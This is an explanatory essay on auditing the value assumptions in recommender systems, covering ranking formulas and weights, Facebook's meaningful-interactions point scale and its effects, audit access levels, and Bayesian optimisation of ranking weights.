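# Auditing the value assumptions built into recommender and optimisation systems

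## What a ranking system assumes about the people it serves

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each person from a collection too large to look through, and puts them in order. Facebook's feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News all depend on one. The software orders items by scoring them, and the scores depend on some idea of what would be good to show. That idea is a value assumption, a claim about what people want or what is good for them that the system acts on whether or not anyone wrote it down. An audit is a systematic examination, by insiders or outsiders, of what a system does and what standard its makers used to build it.

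Companies keep most details of their rankings private, but the basic design is known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it from company blogs, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same stages across platforms.

### How a feed comes about

Automated moderation filters first remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for a later penalty. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, possibly millions, to about 500. On a network built around following, the candidates are mostly recent posts from accounts the user follows. On other platforms, a smaller version of the main ranking model, which needs less computation, often selects the candidates. Items dropped at this stage never reach the main ranking model, even if it would have scored them highly.

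For each candidate, machine-learning models then estimate the probability that this user, shown this item now, will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. Companies train the models on engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, and judge them by how well they predict it. A ranking formula turns the predictions into a single number:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wₖpₖ

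Here pₖ is the predicted probability of action k, and wₖ is the weight by which the formula multiplies it. Items with a higher S appear higher in the feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains that Twitter's formula has this form. Weights can be negative for actions such as Instagram's "See Fewer Posts Like This", and Facebook has personalised its weights to each user. Real formulas are much longer, because platforms add terms for things like suspected clickbait or poor-quality news. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with people from seven platforms, reports that a full ranking often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments.

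The formula scores each item separately, so the top of the list may be ten versions of the same story. A re-ranking stage corrects for this. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts by the same author.

Newer models follow the same outline. *DRanker* (2026) describes a standard pipeline for the Disney+ homepage, which retrieves items and then ranks them. *The Layout Is the Model* (2025) covers generative recommenders, which predict the next item in a user's history much as a language model predicts the next word. These also estimate responses such as watch time or purchases and combine several business objectives into one ranking. A large platform runs many such pipelines. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) count at least six YouTube features that recommend something, each with its own development team and objectives, so an auditor must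 first specify which system to examine.

### Two posts and a weight

An invented case shows how much can hang on one number. Post A, a holiday photograph, has a like probability of 0.10 and a reply probability of 0.01. Post B, a complaint about parking, has 0.04 and 0.03. Give likes a weight of 0.5 and call the reply weight w:

S(A) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.01w = 0.05 + 0.01w

S(B) = 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.03w = 0.02 + 0.03w

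The parking complaint ranks first only if 0.02w is greater than 0.03, so w, the weight on a reply, must exceed 1.5. The photograph leads by 0.06 to 0.05 at w = 1, and the complaint leads by 0.08 to 0.07 at w = 2. Doubling the weights on both replies and likes doesn't change the order, so only their ratio matters. Since a like has a weight of 0.5, the complaint ranks first once a reply counts for more than three likes.

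Somebody has to judge whether a reply is worth three likes, or leave the choice to a procedure that amounts to making that judgement. Even if all four predicted probabilities were exactly right, they would not settle the question.

### Where value assumptions enter

The weights are the easiest of these judgements to identify, but several others come before or after them. A formula can reward only what some model predicts. *DRanker* predicts an engagement score for a title and the expected length of engagement. Such a model cannot distinguish a film that viewers regret finishing from one they treasure, unless the difference shows up in what they watch later.

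Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, points out that a company may care about revenue, contented users or even civic goals, but has no good way to measure how showing one post to one person at one moment contributes to any of them. Engagement data arrive for every post in the feed, so companies use engagement as a measurable proxy for what they want. The meaning of that proxy changes with the design of the screen. Thorburn and colleagues note that if designers enlarge the like button, more people press it and each like becomes weaker evidence that anyone valued the post.

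A judgement about good outcomes can also sit in the training data, before any ranking formula runs. *Unified Supervision for Walmart's Sponsored Search Retrieval* (2026) gives an unusually plain case. For each pairing of a search with a product, Walmart's engineers compute

log(1 + 1.5 × orders + 0.3 × cart additions + 0.1 × clicks + 0.01 × views)

and, after some rescaling, use the result to teach the model which products suit which searches. One order counts for as much as five cart additions, fifteen clicks or 150 views. The engineers arrived at these numbers by searching for the values that performed best on a validation set, a collection of examples for comparing settings. The judgement has not gone away. It has moved into whatever the validation set treats as a right answer. Academic research has older habits of this sort: *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) lists among its defaults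 that preferences are stable and that the steps of a rating scale are equal, as though the distance from two stars to three had to match the distance from four to five.

Even a company that knows exactly what it wants has to estimate the weights that would achieve it. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this when the goal is, for example, to keep users coming back. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can test only a small subset of the possible combinations, and records of past behaviour mix the effect of the ranking with differences between users. Companies therefore rely partly on staff judgement and increasingly on algorithms that search for weights.

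Adding the terms in the formula also builds in an assumption. In a sum, a reply is worth the same number of likes whether a post attracts many likes or none, and strength on one action makes up for weakness on another. Multiplying the terms can change the ranking. With equal weights, adding the probabilities for posts A and B puts A ahead, 0.11 to 0.07, but multiplying them puts B ahead, 0.0012 to 0.0010. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026), on a shopping recommender, describes a multiplicative formula with default weights at one stage of 1.5 for the click rate, 0.75 for the purchase rate, and zero for price.

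The period over which a company measures results also matters. Most deployed recommenders predict only a user's response to the next batch of items, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify. Companies compensate by testing changes over longer periods. A launch experiment typically runs for one or two weeks, while in a holdback test some users go without a team's new features for six to twelve months. Companies ultimately judge a change by the target metric, a long-term figure such as daily active users or revenue.

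Short and long tests can give different results. When YouTube pushed down videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and then risen relative to a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the reverse, removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more items, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Anyone who stopped either test within the first month would have drawn the wrong conclusion about long-run use. But a company that judges a change by use after two years still hasn't asked whether the extra time did its users any good.

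Guardrails limit how far other metrics may move while a team improves its target metric. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news service that has raised the political diversity of its recommendations and then limits how much any later change may reduce it. Without a guardrail, a team can make an outcome worse without noticing. Even with one, small losses can add up. If a guardrail allows each change to lower a metric by 1%, ten changes that each lower it by 0.5% will all pass, and together they will lower it by nearly 5%.

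Finally, a ranking system's designers must decide how to combine outcomes across users. Companies mostly evaluate recommenders by average performance, which can hide large effects on small groups. Cunningham and colleagues observe that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Diet videos that are harmless to most viewers may harm someone with an eating disorder. Measurements can also be less accurate for some groups. Stray and colleagues warn that if older people read more slowly, time spent on an article will overstate how much they liked it. Economists study how to combine many people's preferences under the name of social choice, but the field offers no neutral method. A platform that maximises the total across users accepts a large loss to a few if enough others gain a little.

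### Three standards for "good for the user"

A reader might reply to post B at length, tell a survey that they would like fewer posts of that kind, and sleep badly after the quarrel. The long reply is evidence of revealed preference, which is what an observer infers a person wants from what they do. The survey answer is evidence of stated preference, which is what the person says they want when asked. The bad sleep is evidence about wellbeing, which is how well the person's life goes, measured by mood, life satisfaction, health or other outcomes.

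The everyday case for revealed preference is that people's choices show what they want better than their words do. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford describes the argument that people say they would pay more for healthy food, then order the cheap burger at every meal. Platforms have their own version of this argument. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell over the next three months by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. This comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement, because the normal feeds also used many other factors.

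*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) notes that people can prefer things that harm them because they don't know the consequences, are addicted, or give the future too little weight. Someone who scrolls past midnight out of compulsion leaves the same record as someone who is enjoying it, so the record doesn't show whether the person was worse off. Researchers have since built formal models of this gap between behaviour and preference.

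Surveys can pick up distinctions that behaviour doesn't show. Someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, might like the awards, the artist or the dress. Surveys can also go to a random sample of users, whereas engagement data often comes mostly from a small share of them. But answers depend on the question. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and had struggled to get anything but fours and fives on a five-point scale. Whoever words the survey therefore has a good deal of power. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation. Platforms can question only a few people, so they also train models to predict everyone else's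 answers. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which is weak. A feed that gives people what they ask for may still not be good for others. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that ranking by stated preference reduced angry and hostile posts but might reinforce echo chambers.

Wellbeing has the strongest claim to be what ultimately matters. Gabriel argues that a system that served people's real interests would not help them to harm themselves, and most people accept that wellbeing has core elements, such as health, security and social relationships, even if they disagree about the rest. But wellbeing is hard to use as a guide to ranking, because even significant changes to a ranking typically move broad measures of it by less than 0.05 standard deviations, a twentieth of the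 usual spread between people, over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the change and a comparison group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues caution against reading such results as proof of no effect, because experiments on individuals cannot detect what happens when publishers change what they write to suit the ranking. Still, a company that required a measurable benefit to wellbeing before approving a change would approve almost none.

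### What an audit of values asks

If a platform shows that its reply model is accurate, for example that three in a hundred posts given a reply probability of 0.03 do get a reply, an auditor checking only accuracy could approve it. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the usual accuracy test for a whole ranking, which is whether it places the items a user would select above the rest. This is measured by AUC, the probability that a target item ranks above a randomly chosen non-target item. The paper then applies the same measure to other targets, first videos on the user's main topics, then videos that share the user's political lean, and then videos labelled problematic. A high AUC is welcome for some of these targets and alarming for others, but the formula is the same for all of them.

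A bias audit checks for one value, equal treatment, against a standard set before the audit begins. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses New York City's Local Law 144, which requires such audits for automated hiring tools, as its case study. The auditor calculates, among other figures, the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and the ratios between those rates. A tool with equal rates across groups could pass even if it scored all applicants on something irrelevant to the job.

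An audit of values examines the target that these other audits take as given. The auditor asks what assumption about people the system is built on, who chose it and on what evidence, and whether the people affected would accept it. For the two posts, the auditor would ask why a reply should count for more than three likes, and whether readers of posts like B are glad to have seen them. Few audits had asked such questions when Stray and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022. They cite a review of 62 academic audits of algorithms. Eight covered recommenders, and seven of those looked for distortions such as echo chambers or a narrow range of sources.

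The standard for such an audit can come from someone other than the auditor. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) reports workshops in which members of the public judged a search ranking against values they had worked out themselves in an introductory exercise. The organisers ran their own ranker over a copy of Wikipedia so that they could plant manipulated results and see who noticed. The drawback was that participants were not judging a product that anyone uses.

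### What an auditor can see

How well an auditor can answer these questions depends on their access to the system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where the auditor can only feed in inputs and study the outputs; grey-box access, which adds limited internal information; white-box access to the full system; and "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results. In the auditing literature, "weights" usually means the learned parameters inside a neural network, which can number in the billions. The weights of a ranking formula are a short list of multipliers, which is far more useful to an auditor of values than the learned parameters.

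The table applies five levels of access to posts A and B, on the supposition that B appeared first.

| Access | What the auditor can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, through scripted test accounts or scraping | B came above A | Many different formulas produce that order, and scripts do not behave like people |
| User data, donated by volunteers | Roughly how often real people like and reply to such posts | Volunteers are rarely typical, and their histories are incomplete |
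| Code | The formula adds likes and replies | Code changes constantly and may leave out the numbers |
| Weights | The exact rate of exchange between replies and likes | The numbers come without reasons |
| Internal experiments and decisions | Why the team chose that rate, and what happened when it tried others | The auditor needs the company's cooperation, a leak or legal power |

Specialists disagree about the minimum access an audit needs. Cen and Alur hold that only black-box access is indispensable, because auditors can see how a system behaves in use only by testing the finished system, and the same training data or procedure can produce many different models. Casper and colleagues argue that inputs and outputs alone can mislead, and that auditors should disclose which access they had so that readers can interpret the findings. For audits of values, the second position is more persuasive.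 Even an outsider who knew all four probabilities could infer from the order of A and B only that a reply counts for more than three likes, not whether it counts for four or forty.

Cen and Alur concede that a trained model reveals little about its developers' reasoning. Around 2017, for example, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. They suggest that early access to that objective might have pushed the company to justify the number or drop it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which treats knowledge of a system's learning goal as part of a separate level of access, reports that the auditors of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud algorithm had such access. For recommenders, a few civil society organisations have asked platforms to keep a public change log. According to Stray and colleagues, each entry would record what the operators were trying to do, what data they had,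 and what they changed.

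## From star ratings to weighted reactions, 1994–2021

The first well-known recommenders asked people for ratings and used collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's opinion of an item from the opinions of people with similar tastes. Stray and colleagues trace modern recommender systems back to this method.

### Predicting star ratings

In 1994 researchers at MIT and the University of Minnesota built GroupLens to help readers of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, find articles worth their time. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and the software calculated how closely each pair of readers' past scores correlated. To predict a reader's score for a new article, it started from that reader's average score and adjusted it up or down based on the scores others had given the article, giving more weight to readers with similar past scores.

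Suppose Ana's average score is 3. Ben, whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with hers, gives the article one point more than his own average. Chloe, whose correlation with Ana is only 0.2, gives it two points less than hers. The prediction for Ana is

3 + (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2)) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 3.4

A rating of this kind is a stated preference, given after the person has seen the item. It doesn't measure whether the article did Ana any good, but it at least records a judgement she meant to make.

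Netflix, then a company that rented DVDs by post, turned the accuracy of such predictions into a public contest in 2006. It offered a million dollars to the first team that could reduce the error of its own system by 10%, and paid the prize in 2009. The contest measured error by the root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (r − r̂)² )

Here r is the customer's actual rating, r̂ is the predicted rating, and n is the number of ratings. Because the errors are squared, a two-star error counts four times as much as a one-star error. The winners reduced the RMSE from about 0.95 stars to about 0.86.

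Squared error builds in the assumption that the steps of a rating scale are equal. Predicting two stars when the viewer gives one carries the same penalty as predicting five when the viewer gives four. Nobody asked viewers whether those steps are equal. For many people the biggest step may be from two stars to three, because it separates a wasted evening from a decent one.

A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average rating. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to give film P two stars or five, and is certain to give film Q three. P's average is 3.5, so P ranks first. But suppose the five ratings, from one star to five, are worth 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6 to this viewer. The ratings are still in the same order, but P is worth 3.5 on average and Q is worth 4, so Q should rank first. The ratings alone cannot show which spacing is right.

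An ordinal scale has a known order but unknown spacing, while an interval scale has equal steps. In 2011, the recommender researcher Xavier Amatriain complained that his field routinely treated ordinal scales as interval scales. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand argue that it still does. They cite a review of research on recommender evaluation from 2017 to 2022, in which 32% of papers used a single metric and many still reported root mean square error (RMSE) or a similar metric that also assumes equal steps.

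The complaint applies most directly to models that predict ratings, and most commercial feeds no longer do. But the three authors also object to the methods that replaced RMSE. Researchers now usually test whether a model can pick out the items a person found in the past. A model gets no credit for suggesting something better that the person never came across. The contest's small gains in accuracy had not reliably improved the service either. Konstan and Riedl, cited in the same paper, observed at about the time of Amatriain's complaint that small changes in error did little for users' experience.

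### From clicks to viewing time

Ratings are also scarce, because most people watch or read without giving one. Clicks and views accumulate without any effort from the user. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes YouTube researchers on why they trained their model on completed views. They explained in 2016 that, although the site also had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, they used views as evidence of what people wanted because they had "orders of magnitude more" viewing history.

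People click before they see an item, so clicks measure the appeal of its title and thumbnail, and a misleading title can get as many clicks as an honest one. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching over videos that only got clicks. Viewers who feel tricked usually leave within seconds, so using viewing time corrects for the worst clickbait.

The new measure had its own built-in assumption, that time spent watching any video was worthwhile. A two-minute guide to fixing a leaking tap counted for less than a half-hour video that never got to the point.

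YouTube later added satisfaction surveys, which brought back star ratings as a way to correct the behavioural data. It asked samples of viewers to rate videos they had watched from one to five stars, counted the watch time as valued only if the rating was four or five, and trained a model to predict how other viewers would answer. This cut-off doesn't require equal steps between ratings, but it assumes that a three-star video counts for no more than a one-star video, and a five-star video for no more than a four-star one.

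Facebook's ranking changed in a similar way. Its 2010 formula, EdgeRank, was short enough to write on a card:

priority = affinity × item-type weight ÷ age

Affinity was an estimate of how much the user wanted to hear from the person posting. The item-type weight reflected engineers' beliefs about what people found engaging, with photographs, for instance, weighted above text. Narayanan explains that staff set both by hand. Machine-learning models that predicted likes, comments and shares soon replaced these hand-set values.

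By 2015, Facebook's own surveys had shown that these actions could both understate and overstate people's interest in a post. Yu and Tas (2015), in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, reported that people often cared about posts they had not liked, commented on or shared, so the company added viewing time to its ranking. Six months later, Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) reported that hoaxes attracted many comments and reshares, which the ranking normally treated as signs of interest, even though people told the company they would rather not see them. Just over two years later, Facebook gave comments and reshares the largest weights in its feed.

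### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change in January 2018. He wanted services that "aren't just fun to use, but also good for people's well-being" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). He wrote that too much video and news was a passive experience. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, told users in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would now favour posts that sparked conversations and "meaningful interactions between people".

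A month earlier, the Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had set out the company's evidence in *Hard Questions*. They described an experiment in which students told to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students told to post or talk to friends. They also reported a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University in which people who sent or received more messages, comments and timeline posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The effects were stronger with close friends, and broadcasting a status update to everyone was not enough. This evidence was about talking to people one cares about, which is not what happens in most of a public comment thread.

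Zuckerberg presented the change as giving up some of the time people spent on the site. Total time had already fallen by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017, after early steps such as changes to video recommendations. But the number of daily users rose slightly over the same period, according to WSHU (2018), an American public radio station.

Facebook also had a second motive, according to internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that people had for years been posting less about their own lives. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. In a training video, an employee combined the two motives, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app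 that was bad for them. If that is right, users' wellbeing and the company's business interest align in the long run. The company still had to express "meaningful" in numbers, and it gave itself little time to do so.

Staff settled on the goal in November 2017 and finished the first version by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the leaked notes, describes how staff chose the numbers. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many further posts people would write in response.

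The scale therefore combined survey answers about what people valued with experimental estimates of what would make them post more. An interaction could lead people to post more without being one they valued highly. The survey also found that people cared more about who was interacting than about how, and that many cared little about having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

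The table gives the points for the first half of 2018, with the later changes that the reporting records.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | None reported |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love", "haha" or "angry" | 5 | "Angry" fell to 1.5 and then to 0 during 2020 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | Reshares were worth 1.5 by 2020 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 | None reported |
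| Significant comment or message | 30 | Comments kept a high weight in 2020 |
| Significant reshare | 30 | Reshares were worth 1.5 by 2020 |

"Significant" meant containing at least five different words or word-like units or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. Published accounts disagree on some details. Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an RSVP, while Metz and CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* report 15. The CBS News article also reports 15 points for an ordinary comment.

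A multiplier then adjusted the total for the relationship between the people involved, for example 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Narayanan, who pieced the ranking together from public descriptions and the leaked documents, gives it roughly this form:

score = closeness × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

As before, each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is its weight. Narayanan reads the closeness term as a deliberate preference for friends and family, even if it somewhat reduces short-term engagement. If people just engaged more with their friends' posts, the prediction models would learn that without a separate term.

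If every reply to the holiday photograph and the parking complaint from the earlier example is long enough to be significant, the photograph scores 0.10 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.40 and the complaint scores 0.04 + 30 × 0.03 = 0.94. The complaint ranks first whenever a reply is worth more than three likes, and Facebook had made it worth thirty. If the photograph comes from a friend with a multiplier of 1 and the complaint from a stranger, the complaint's score falls to 0.28 and the photograph ranks first. But if the complaint comes from someone in the same group, it scores 0.47 and still ranks first.

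Even at the lowest multiplier, a stranger's significant comment earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine one-point likes from a friend. A five-word insult earned the same as five words of comfort. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research institute, pointed out to Metz that the note describing the survey didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

Facebook also measured its success by adding up the points for the interactions that took place. This made the scale hard for Facebook to correct, because a ranking that produced more comments would look like an improvement even if 30 points was more than a comment was worth to people.

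### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked by the company's usual measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved daily user numbers. Time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, although Metz describes a later internal note that recorded an increase in time spent looking at feeds. Staff also found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and meaningful to users than those from distant acquaintances.

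But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt the quality of their feeds had gone down. The benefits also varied by place. In India the change reduced the number of daily users on Android phones. By the end of September, within nine months of introducing a measure meant to apply everywhere, Facebook had moved 11 countries to a mixture that included more video.

Facebook also received complaints from outside the company. That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official about the posts that were doing well. A BuzzFeed list of remarks that nearly all white people had supposedly made had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing about race. Its articles on self-care and animals got less notice, and his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".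 Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and a provocative subject may produce both the quarrels and the clicks, but the incentive for publishers to choose such subjects is much the same either way.

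Political parties described the same incentive. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties were describing their own conduct and had an interest in blaming Facebook. But they described a change in what gets written, an effect that experiments on individual users cannot detect.

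Other staff examined what the reactions meant. One researcher wrote in November 2019 that shares, "angry" reactions and "haha" reactions were much more common on low-quality political news and on political and health misinformation. Another wrote a month later, in a report quoted by CBS News, that people who commented to express displeasure did not know the ranking would count their comments as meaningful engagement and show them more of the same. In Myanmar, users took "haha" on a serious post as an insult, but the ranking gave it five points there, as it did everywhere else.

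The most specific finding concerned a term that staff called "downstream MSI", short for "meaningful social interactions". Most terms in the formula predict what the user will do with a post, but this one predicted what other people would do after a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because strangers further along the chain were likely to argue about it. This evidence is stronger than the complaints from publishers and parties because Facebook tested the change directly. In early tests, reducing the term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and the company made that change in spring 2020.

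Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, then proposed extending the change to other posts. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". A leaked Facebook planning note gives a reason for the extension. The software that identified political posts missed many of them in what the company called at-risk countries, so a fix limited to such posts protected those countries less. The note also lists MSI among "core growth metrics", although it was introduced as a measure of what was good for people, and a drop in it could now block changes meant to help them.

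Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 in early 2020, and in September staff announced that it would go to zero. According to a July planning document quoted by Metz, the team was choosing between 0 and 0.5 for this last step and consulted the communications department to see whether one was "more externally defendable".

Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero removed the reward for clicking it, but angry readers who typed a few words instead still added a comment, which carried far more weight. Reshares, once worth up to 30 points, had fallen to 1.5 by the first half of 2020, while comments remained far more important than anything else. Narayanan thinks this emphasis on comments probably helped posts designed to start arguments and so may also have backfired, though he says only further internal documents could settle the question.

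### Facebook's defence

Facebook answered its critics when the documents came out in 2021. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff, maintains that research on wellbeing had driven the change and that the company had kept refining it. It says that showing more posts from friends and family inevitably meant showing more from the "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It also argues that political polarisation in the United States began decades before social media, that polarisation has fallen in several countries where many people use Facebook, and that divisive material also circulates on messaging apps that have no ranking. A spokeswoman told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three separate tests before launch.

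Most of this answers the charge that Facebook is the main cause of a divided society. The company's points on that are reasonable, and nothing in the leaked notes refutes them. But its staff had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded publishers and parties for provoking people, which can be true even if polarisation has older and larger causes. Facebook partly accepted this claim. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. He also said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is a good reason to look for such effects before a launch.

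The claim about wellbeing is weaker than the memo implies. Valkenburg and co-authors later reviewed research on active and passive social media use and found that most studies did not support the expected links with wellbeing. They suggest that time spent in active or passive use is too coarse a measure, and that studies should consider what the content is like, who sends it and who receives it. Facebook's points had the same weakness, because they took account of the relationship between two people but not the tone of what one said to the other.

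### How outsiders learned the weights

Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, copied the internal documents and disclosed them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress. A group of 17 news organisations obtained redacted versions. In 2018 Facebook had publicly announced that conversations would count for more, but not that a comment could count for as much as thirty likes. Peretti had to work out the incentive from his own traffic, and field studies that asked users about the posts in their feeds came later.

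Once the weights were public, anyone could discuss them, because understanding that an angry face is worth five likes takes no knowledge of machine learning. Facebook's staff had been arguing about the weights in those terms for years. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list internal notes on whether a sticker left as a comment should get less weight and on how to exclude bullying from the count. People had chosen these values and could give reasons for them, although Facebook was also starting to tune its ranking with Bayesian optimisation, an automated search for good settings.

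An auditor needs the reasons behind the weights as well as the numbers. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023) argue in *Mapping Value(s) in AI* that even with a platform's source code and trained models, outsiders would still have much to explain, above all why its designers decided as they did. The "angry" reaction is an example. Only the July 2020 document shows that public relations helped to decide between a weight of 0 and 0.5. A table of weights would just show a fall from 5 to 0, which looks like an admission that anger had been overvalued.

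Leaked documents need careful reading too. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, prompted by a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, warns that journalists had been naive about the role of posts on the company's internal network. An employee's post is evidence of what that employee thought, and colleagues often disagreed in the comments. A project's budget, or a decision to launch or block a change, is better evidence of what the company valued, so Stepanov's account of her meeting with Zuckerberg carries more weight than a dozen posts by unhappy employees.

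Leaked documents also cover only the period before the source left. Narayanan found few documents from after the first half of 2020 and could not tell whether Facebook had made any major changes to the weights since. The effects of the changes are also hard to follow from outside. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), most research on how Facebook's ranking affects the visibility of news still focused on the changes of 2018 and 2020.

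## Algorithms begin to set the weights, 2019–2026

At Facebook, a person had to choose how many likes an angry reaction was worth, so staff could argue about whether it should be five. From about 2019, researchers at the large platforms described leaving such choices to a tuner, an algorithm that sets another system's weights. People still decide what the tuner should maximise and what it must not damage.

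### Searching for weights by experiment

A live test of one set of weights on a random group of users may take a week or longer, and ten weights with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations. Bayesian optimisation finds good settings with a few dozen tests. *Efficient tuning of online systems using Bayesian optimization* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2018) explains how Facebook uses it.

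Engineers begin by testing a batch of settings scattered across the permitted range. They then fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to estimate how the weights affect the metric they care about. The model gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for any setting, tested or not. It treats similar settings as having similar effects, so the margin is narrower near tested settings and wider far from them.

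The model then helps to choose the next test. A common rule compares each untested setting x with x*, the best setting so far:

I(x) = max(0, f(x) − f(x*))

f is the metric, and I is the improvement over the current best. Because f(x) is uncertain, the algorithm averages I over the model's possible values, weighted by their probability, and picks the setting with the highest average. Suppose one setting will almost certainly beat the current best by 1 point, while another has an even chance of being 4 points better or 4 points worse. A loss counts as zero improvement, so the expected improvements are 1 and 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the algorithm tests the riskier setting. The engineers add the result to the model and repeat the process until they run out of tests or stop finding improvements.

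The rule counts a failed test as zero, since the company can always keep its old weights, but the users in the test group have still had a worse feed for a week. Letham and colleagues point out that the model reduces this harm, because it learns to avoid settings that are likely to do badly.

In *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, Letham and Bakshy (2019) applied the method to Facebook's News Feed. They report five searches, each over 10 to 20 parameters of the ranking formula. Each search maximised one metric subject to three to five constraints on others, and needed to test only about 40 to 50 settings on real users. As an example of a target, they mention a measure of meaningful interactions, the goal Facebook had adopted in 2018.

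So few live tests would not normally be enough for so many parameters, so the researchers added a simulator. It replayed past sessions under a changed formula and added up the existing models' predictions of outcomes such as comments. The simulator tended to exaggerate the effects, probably because it did not account for the limits on people's time and attention. But its errors were regular enough that the statistical model could use the live results to correct for them.

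One search covered 13 parameters with three constraints. It began by testing 20 scattered settings live and 100 in the simulator. Most of the live settings broke a constraint, and none of the others beat the existing weights, which staff had tuned by hand. In each of two further rounds, the algorithm proposed 30 settings, ran them through the simulator and sent the most promising to live tests. These rounds found clearly better settings that met all three constraints. The second round improved on the first by moving closer to the constraints. A search like this will tend to use up any slack a team leaves when setting a constraint.

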